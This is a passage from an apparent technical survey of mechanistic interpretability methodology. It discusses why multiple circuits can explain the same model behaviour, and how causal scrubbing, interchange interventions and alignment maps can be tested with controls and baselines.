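Rai and colleagues' results indicate how hard it is for a circuit to satisfy such a claim. Suppose an IOI circuit must recover at least half of the logit difference on each of their seven IOI datasets, under a single ablation rule. Only two of the seven EAP-IG circuits from GPT-2 small would qualify, the one found on sentences with the answer second and the one found on three-person sentences. The circuit found on both name orders together, the dataset closest to the usual IOI one, recovers only 0.40 of the logit difference on sentences with the answer first.

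A researcher could instead test the circuit's average score over the family, with declared weights. This test is easier to pass but supports a weaker claim, because a circuit can score well on average and still fail on one template. Reporting the score and its confidence interval for every combination would let readers see where the circuit does badly.

Neither test covers templates outside the family. To generalize to other templates, the researcher would have to draw templates at random from a larger collection and treat each template, not each sentence, as one observation. To show with 95% confidence that a circuit works on at least 90% of the collection, it would have to work on all 29 of 29 randomly drawn templates. The standard IOI dataset has 15 templates. Even if they were a random sample and the circuit worked on all of them, this would show only that it works on at least 82% of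 such templates, at the same confidence, however many sentences the researcher generated from each.

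## Different circuits that pass the same tests

Two IOI circuits made of different edges could each beat 99% of random subgraphs on every template and under every ablation in the declared family. Showing that one circuit beats random subgraphs therefore doesn't rule out the other. Testing more prompts wouldn't help choose between them, because both would continue to pass. Researchers have found such alternatives in toy networks and in language models, and they disagree about how much this matters.

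### Ties that more data cannot break

Suppose two circuits each recover exactly 90% of a model's logit difference on average. On 100 prompts, one might score 88% and the other 93%, and sampling error would mislead a researcher who chose the higher-scoring circuit. On a million prompts, both would score about 90.0%, with almost no sampling error, but the researcher would still have no reason to prefer either circuit. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from all the alternatives, so neither circuit is identifiable here.

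*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by splitting an interpretability task into three parts: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[ D(q(M), e(q)) ], with q drawn from μ

q(M) is the true answer to question q for the network M, and e(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest L. In a faithfulness test, the only question is what the model outputs on each prompt. Using more prompts improves the estimate of each circuit's L but can't distinguish two circuits with the same L.

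Different circuits can pass the same tests for two main reasons. The first is underspecification, where the allowed explanations are so flexible that many of them fit. This is common with probes, and narrowing the set of explanations helps. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. This calls for more varied questions.

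### A network with two pathways

The smallest example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes that copy it, A = X and B = X. The output Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so the network always outputs X, and either internal node alone would be enough to do this. The circuits run under zero ablation, and intervening on a node outside a circuit does not change that circuit's output.

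| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary faithfulness test uses only the columns without interventions, X = 0 and X = 1. Three circuits match the network perfectly in those columns, and two of them, A only and B only, are tied for smallest. Other measures of simplicity can't break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike scores both circuits the same.

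The interventions in the last two columns distinguish the circuits. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 even when X is 0, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is set to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network everywhere, and a minimality test would have rejected it. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion also selects the circuit with both nodes.

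Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass every test. The interventions to add are obvious in this network, but a large network may have redundant pathways that are active only on certain inputs, and finding interventions that distinguish them is an open problem.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections. They ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

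They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading is valid if the neurons' activations are consistent with the gates assigned to them. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A cut-off between 0.1 and 0.4 makes the neuron an OR gate, and one between 0.4 and 0.9 makes it an AND gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 536 each.

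Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They tested a match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both of the XOR algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, with 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 when its hidden layers had two neurons each, and 910,000 when they had five. No network had exactly one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because each gate could use less of the network. The problem can also arise without training, since untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had more than one valid explanation, although Méloux and colleagues give no counts for them.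 Unlike the networks in a randomised-network test, these networks do compute the gate, so the explanations are competing accounts of a real computation rather than false positives.

The large totals overstate the disagreement. Another of their XOR networks had 114,230 valid gate readings, but when they tested all 56 XOR formulas of limited depth by swapping activations, only four fitted, with 12 assignments to neurons between them. Two of these formulas are the other two with the intermediate values negated, on the same neurons, so the 12 assignments amount to six explanations. Four of the six include a redundant step. The other two omit it and differ only in which of two neurons represents "A or B", much like the pair of pathways in the smallest example. The two searches did not consider the same candidates, but the contrast suggests that most of the 114,230 readings survived because the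 first test was weak.

It is also unclear how far the counts apply to bigger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 accurate circuits. But these circuits are nearly identical, because they share all of the about 117,000 connections in the earlier layers and can differ only in the 21 connections in the last ones.

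### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

For a language model, no one can list every circuit, but a search can look for rivals deliberately. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, started from DiscoGP, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. It looks for a small circuit that does the task under zero ablation and whose complement fails. After finding one circuit R, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

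penalty = (1/|E|) Σ p(e), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and p(e), a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the search currently favours keeping edge e.

On the IOI task in GPT-2, this gave two circuits that both preferred the right name on every test sentence.

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
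| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of their combined set of edges. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. They got similar results on other common benchmarks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement. Both circuits for each task scored at least 91%, and the overlap between them ranged from 4% to 11% across tasks.

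Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many competing mechanisms for one task, all present in normal operation, unlike the backup heads of the IOI circuit, which take over only after other heads fail. They also argue mathematically that if the contributions of edges to the output roughly add up, there are so many possible edge sets that many different sets must have nearly the same sum. When the model scores the right answer higher by some margin, those sets will also give the same answer.

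The GPT-2 results fit less well with the idea of two independent pathways. In the small network with nodes A and B, removing A does no harm because B remains. In GPT-2, removing circuit 1 leaves 1,193 of circuit 2's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the remaining edges outside circuit 2 interfere with it.

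Some evidence suggests that the shared edges matter. Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence against a common core. But if the circuits were independent random sets of edges of the same size, no edge would appear in all 20, and these 11 edges alone reached more than 90% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues reduced this core further, to three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified 10.7 as one of two heads that work against the right answer in the intact model. Without its query and key inputs, the head can't select which words to attend to. It probably attends to all of them equally and lowers each name's score according to how often the name occurs,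 which would penalise the repeated name most. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer through a different mechanism from the full model's.

Removing the three edges from the circuits Chen and colleagues had found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded those edges never found a circuit above 80%. They still argue that the core is dispensable, because they found accurate circuits without it when they searched each name order separately. This is weak evidence, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can score 100% by always choosing the first name, without identifying the indirect object.

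The choice of criterion also affects how many competing circuits pass. When Chen and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, and required circuits only to give the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. They regard the higher overlap as a misleading appearance of stability, but it would also be expected if the stricter criterion rules out more circuits.

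### Seventy-five circuits and one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits that differ but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, although the two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and must produce the target. They took the words from four frequency bands in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three datasets per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random edge sets of the same size.

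Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from different datasets within one band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more. A researcher who compared just one circuit for rare words with one for common words might have concluded that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

Four results led Bayat Makou and colleagues to conclude that there is only one mechanism:

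- Edges found in only one condition helped almost as much in the others. When added to the edges common to all conditions, they raised accuracy elsewhere by 81% to 97% as much as in their own condition.
- Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.
- In those larger models, replacing the internal state at the last position with one from a prompt in another band made the model produce the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time.
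- The same analysis did detect two mechanisms in small Transformers trained to use either copying or a memorised table, depending on the first token. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The second result is the strongest, because it identifies a shared structure. The first shows that the circuits compute the same function, but not that they compute it in the same way. In the network with nodes A and B, a circuit with either node would also work on any input. The swaps in the third result worked best in late layers, where the state at the last position may already contain the answer, so two different mechanisms could pass this test. The small Transformers in the fourth result had to learn two different rules, so that result doesn't show whether the analysis could detect two ways of carrying out one rule.

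The claim that the circuits share one mechanism holds for the algorithm and the roles of the heads. Some heads attend to the previous word, and later heads use their output to find the earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what followed. Most of this mechanism appears in every condition. The circuits still differ in their individual edges, and the edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model.

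A coarser evaluation can hide this difference. If the experimenter keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the common core, accuracy in the largest model rises by 85 percentage points, but the improvement comes from edges that the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't establish whether the model contains redundant pathways or whether the search could merely return any of several small subgraphs. They suggest targeted ablations of several circuits to find out.

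### How the comparison changes the answer

Agreement between heads can be an artefact. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained Transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each proof needs one rule or a combination of several. The wording varies at random while the rules stay fixed, so differences between circuits can't come from a change in the task.

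Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of an ordinary network with those of a network trained to keep 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was low for groups of connections, sometimes close to that of a random baseline. It was much higher for the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. Such a rule can select the same heads in both networks even if the scores don't favour them. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

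These circuits come from different networks, so they are not rival explanations of one network. The warning still applies to claims that two circuits share a higher-level mechanism. Such claims need their own baseline, because any two circuits look more alike when described more coarsely.

### Realism, simplicity and usefulness

A realist expects the network to implement one particular algorithm, regardless of what the tests can establish. This is reasonable because the network is a fixed set of calculations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject this view, but argues that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. The realist's position holds up well in the network with nodes A and B, where the correct answer is both nodes and two interventions reveal it.

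Other ties may be impossible to break by experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Experimenters can usually test rival claims about which edges matter, because they can set any value inside a network and the claims usually predict different results for some intervention. But rival descriptions of the same calculation may predict the same result for every intervention. For example, no experiment could distinguish the XOR formulas that differ only in whether a neuron represents a statement or its negation, and a realist could reasonably treat them as one explanation.

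Simplicity is a common way to choose between theories that fit equally well. It can legitimately narrow the set of allowed explanations, but it often leaves more than one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. Similarly, one GPT-2 circuit has 131 fewer edges than the other, but that is hardly a reason to believe it. Simplicity can also favour the wrong explanation. The smallest circuits in the two-node network omit half the mechanism, and the three-edge IOI circuit is by far the simplest available but probably misdescribes the model.

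For a pragmatist, an explanation only has to predict and control the model's behaviour, so several can be acceptable at once. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a method that finds concepts in a network's activations. Critics showed that the method's interventions could activate a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders argued, in part, that the resulting explanation still predicted and controlled the output.

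*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists about what explanations are for, but adds that claims of usefulness also need a null model and a measure of uncertainty. Rival circuits also matter for control. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour and knows only the circuit with node A will remove A and find that nothing changes. Both circuits predict ordinary outputs equally well, but neither is enough for disabling the behaviour.

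Better searches and more careful baselines reduce errors, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many past improvements were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem, but when the criterion permits several circuits, a better search only finds more of them. Méloux and colleagues used complete enumeration, which no search can improve on, and found 85 perfect circuits.

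### Reporting a set of circuits

If the evidence permits several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. In the two-node network, a researcher with only ordinary outputs should report that either pathway suffices. With limited data, the researcher would report a confidence set, which contains every explanation the data do not rule out. The researcher should also state which questions and kinds of explanation the analysis allowed, since a short list of candidates can make one look unique.

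Existing methods could be combined to do this for circuits:

1. Repeat the search with a penalty for reusing edges, as Chen and colleagues did.
2. Score the results on fresh prompts and keep every circuit that falls within a stated margin of the best.
3. Find interventions for which the remaining circuits predict different results, and try them on the whole model.
4. Discard the circuits whose predictions fail, and report the rest, with the edges they share.

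One useful intervention on the two GPT-2 circuits would be to ablate only the 1,193 edges found in circuit 2 but not in circuit 1. If circuit 1 is a complete explanation, this should not impair the model's performance on the task. The researcher would then separately ablate the 1,062 edges found only in circuit 1. If the model still performs the task after each ablation, it probably either has two pathways or relies mostly on the 96 shared edges. Running those 96 edges alone would help to distinguish these cases. If the model fails after each ablation, each circuit is probably part of a larger mechanism. Ablating random sets of edges of the same sizes would show how much damage to expect from ablation itself.

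Sheng and Fu ran a targeted test of this kind. Their circuits for proofs that combine rules contained components absent from the circuits for single rules. Removing these components from a sparse network lowered accuracy on combined proofs but mostly preserved it on the corresponding single-rule proofs. This is better evidence that the components help combine rules than the difference between the circuits alone.

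In a large model, the reported set of explanations will include only those the search found. Passing an additional intervention test doesn't make an explanation unique, because an incompatible one may pass it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to each explanation and updates it after every experiment. The probabilities stay spread across rival explanations until the evidence separates them, and the researcher can choose the next intervention to reduce that uncertainty the most.

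## Testing what the components compute

Wang and colleagues' explanation of indirect object identification (IOI) contains two claims about the same 26 heads. The first, about location, is that these heads produce the behaviour. The second, about function, is that some of them detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining name. Tests of subgraphs address only the first claim. If a researcher swapped the labels of the detecting and copying heads, the explanation would be wrong, but the circuit would contain the same edges, so it would get the same faithfulness score and beat the same random subgraphs.

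To test a claim about what the components compute, a researcher has to derive predictions from the proposed algorithm and check them inside the network. The two best-known methods do this by copying internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

### Causal scrubbing

Any account of what a component computes implies that the component treats some inputs as interchangeable. If a head registers only whether a number is even, the rest of the network should work just as well with the head's output on 4 as with its output on 10. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this idea into a general test.

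The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small graph whose nodes are the intermediate results of the proposed algorithm, and matches each node to a part of the network. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. For each matched component that feeds the output, pick another input at random from those that give its node the same value as the reference input does.
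3. For the unmatched components that feed the output, pick any input at random and use their values on it.
4. Treat the components that feed each matched component in the same way, and continue back to the input.
5. Run the network with all these replacements, and average its performance over many reference inputs.

The score is the share of performance that remains. In one experiment, Redwood Research set 100% at the intact model's loss (a measure of error) and 0% at the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

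For IOI, suppose the hypothesis is that the detecting heads pass on only whether the first or the second name in the opening pair occurs again, and the copying heads then copy the other name. The reference sentence is "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", where the second name occurs again. The second name also occurs again in "When Sarah and Paul went for a walk, Paul gave an apple to", so under the hypothesis the two sentences are interchangeable for the detecting heads. The experimenter runs the network on the reference sentence but replaces the detecting heads' outputs with those from the sentence about Sarah and Paul. The copying heads still have access to "Mary" and "John", and the signal they receive still rules out the second name, so the network should still answer "Mary".

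If the detecting heads pass on the repeated name itself, the swapped signal rules out "Paul", who isn't in the reference sentence, and nothing then favours "Mary" over "John". The logit difference might fall from 3.5 to 0.5, for example. Keeping only 14% of the performance would count against the hypothesis. Ablating everything outside the circuit could not reveal this mistake, because the detecting heads would keep their original outputs whichever account was right.

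### Strict, but without a reference distribution

Redwood Research tried the method on a small Transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. The basic hypothesis was that only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and the third checks the nesting. Further claims described how the heads compute these results.

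| Hypothesis | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads do it | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head does it | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score falls because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The most specific version combined values from up to 51 inputs in one run, so even small errors in the hypothesis could add up. A hypothesis under which every detail of the input matters permits no swaps and scores 100%. Readers can therefore learn little from a score unless they know how specific the hypothesis is.

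Causal scrubbing is not a significance test, because it does not measure how much performance would remain under wrong but equally specific hypotheses. Without that comparison, the 72% score alone is not enough to judge how surprising the result is. The 0% mark is a single reference point, so it does not show how such scores vary.

In a second experiment, Redwood Research studied induction heads in a two-layer model. The model kept 35% of its performance when scrambled according to a simple hypothesis and 86% under a revised one. The revised hypothesis let information flow along more paths, which left less for the procedure to scramble, so the score was likely to rise somewhat even if some of the added paths did not matter. Because the researchers revised the hypothesis in response to its score, the final version needs a check on fresh data, as does a circuit found by search.

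One objection to causal scrubbing is that it is too strict a test for legitimate circuits. A hypothesis can be right about the main mechanism and still lose much of the performance, because components often carry minor information that short explanations leave out. Redwood Research acknowledges a related inconsistency: the method permits swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values, yet in practice researchers accept hypotheses that recover less than 100% of the performance. The rule also works badly for continuous quantities, because if no two inputs have exactly the same value at a node, the procedure cannot swap any of them there, even when their values are almost identical.

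In other cases, causal scrubbing scores a hypothesis too highly. It cannot separate two features that always occur together in the dataset. If the right answer is the first name in every IOI prompt, "the repeated name" and "the second name" are the same word, so a hypothesis based on either gets the same score. Omitting a harmful component can also inflate the score. For example, if a hypothesis omits the IOI heads that make the right name less likely, the procedure can scramble their output. Performance then rises, which can hide the damage from other omissions. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to change its score as much as possible, since a large change would show that the original left out something important.

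### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact. Researchers can also make swaps that should change the output, and check whether it changes as the algorithm predicts. This is the main test in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes a + b and then adds c. To test whether a certain component stores a + b, a researcher runs the network on a source input, copies the component's value into a run on a base input, and lets that run continue. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the algorithm's intermediate result changes from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the component stores only a, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

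| Base | Source | Predicted output | Component stores a + b | Component stores only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 3, 3, 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 5, 1, 4 | 2, 1, 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of input pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In this example, the accuracy is 100% if the component stores a + b and 50% if it stores only a, although both networks add correctly in ordinary use. In the second case, the hypothesis that it stores a + b is wrong, but the outputs still match on two of the four pairs because the base and the source have the same b. The score therefore depends on which pairs the researcher chooses, and confidence bounds on it cover only sampling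 error.

An intermediate result may correspond to a direction in the network's internal state that involves many neurons, rather than to a component of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. It learns a rotation of the internal state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between inputs, and rotates the state back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed.

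*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under all the corresponding interventions, this does not show where the network represents each variable. To show this, the researcher also needs an alignment that assigns each variable its own separate part of the network.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's internal state into coordinates where the algorithm's variables are separate. Causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

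- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer
- every layer has some internal state that leads to each possible output
- the network is wide and deep enough to match the algorithm's steps

The proof works because each internal state identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore act as a lookup table. For every combination of values that a swap can produce, it selects an internal state that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

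Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons receives four short vectors and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, accuracy for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested where the network holds this information. Non-linear maps removed that evidence, because their accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

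The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training did not always find one. An algorithm that stores the first vector stayed near 50% under every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit more than 99% of a training set of only 1,000 examples, so Sutter and colleagues think the maps lacked the capacity for the full task.

They also tested IOI on four Pythia models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Like the hypothesis in the scrubbing example, their algorithm has one intermediate result: which of the two names is repeated. Only the two larger models learned to do IOI, yet with non-linear maps the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. It also fitted the two smaller models after training, though less well. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every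 stage, including before training. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

In these experiments, the training and test sentences were different but contained the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one reasonably accurate. The map for the random model had apparently depended on particular names, so testing on new names showed that the explanation was false.

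### Restricting the maps

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that early answers required only some mapping between the system's states and those of the computation. A series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Geiger and colleagues base their own account on causal abstraction and argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The experiment with new names is an example of how generalisation can help.

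The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable if networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues argue that linear maps may be too weak to find the algorithm, while unrestricted maps can find any algorithm, and that there is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. They recommend linear maps where a researcher has reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

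Linear maps can also produce false explanations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace (a set of directions in the internal state) can change the output as if a feature had changed, even when the network does not normally use that subspace. The patch does this by activating a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues conclude that claims based on subspace patching need additional evidence. In a published reply, Wu and colleagues argued that using normally inactive directions does not in itself make an intervention flawed.

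Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related error that needs no dormant pathway. Their thought experiment concerns the false claim that a model chooses between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender. The numbers here are invented to show how a test could support it. Suppose two numbers describe the internal state:

- The first is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and no later part of the network uses it.
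- The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines the verb.

"The man next to the counter" gives the state (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). A linear map can add the two numbers, which gives −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. To give the man's sentence the woman's sum, the intervention adds 2 to each number. The state becomes (0, 1), and the network outputs "are" because the second number now signals a plural. The opposite swap gives (0, −3) and the output "is". These results make gender appear to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it.

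A pair of sentences about women would expose this error. The swap would change nothing, so the network would answer "is", while the false algorithm predicts "are". Tests that use only pairs with different genders would miss it. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found features of this general kind in real models on two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

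### Controls for claims about function

A natural control for a search flexible enough to find a false algorithm is to give it one deliberately and measure how well it does. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) does this for 29 linguistic tasks in Pythia models. Each search method it tests looks for one direction that controls a choice such as "he" or "she". In the control task, the inputs stay the same, but the intervention has to make the model produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". No model should have a mechanism for this, so success reflects the power of the search.

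The effect is a log odds-ratio, where 0 means no effect and 3 means the intervention multiplies the odds of the desired word by about 20. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table gives the averages for the largest model tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
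| Difference between the two classes' average states | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of it disappears after subtracting the control, and the probe is more selective. DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the model's output during training, which Arora and colleagues think explains much of its advantage. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this, because every other method in the table beats them easily. The control is a baseline and doesn't give a p-value, because each task has only one arbitrary pair of words. Repeating the search with many pairs would show how much the control effect varies.

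Another control is an algorithm that gives the right answers but isn't the one the network uses. Sutter and colleagues used a task with six vectors in three consecutive pairs, where the output is true if the two vectors in the middle pair are equal and so are those in at least one other pair. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, and separately whether the middle and last pairs both match. The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches, and separately whether the first or last pair does. Both have two intermediate results and always give the same output. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one for each algorithm, to use that algorithm in the second layer, so they knew which explanation was correct for each network.

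| Algorithm the network uses | Accuracy of the right algorithm, linear map | Accuracy of the wrong algorithm, linear map |
|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 100% | about 75% |
| And-Or | about 100% | about 65% |

With linear maps, the right algorithm scored clearly higher than the other. With non-linear maps, the two scored almost the same in the first network, and both scored 100% in the second. The linear results also show why an accuracy of 75% would be weak evidence if a researcher had tested only one algorithm.

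A single wrong algorithm per network is not enough to form a reference distribution. Under the counting rule for randomised networks, a p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 wrong algorithms, all scoring below the proposed one. They would have to be about as complex as the proposed algorithm and as easy to fit. None could be a restatement of it, like the XOR formulas that differ only in negating an intermediate value.
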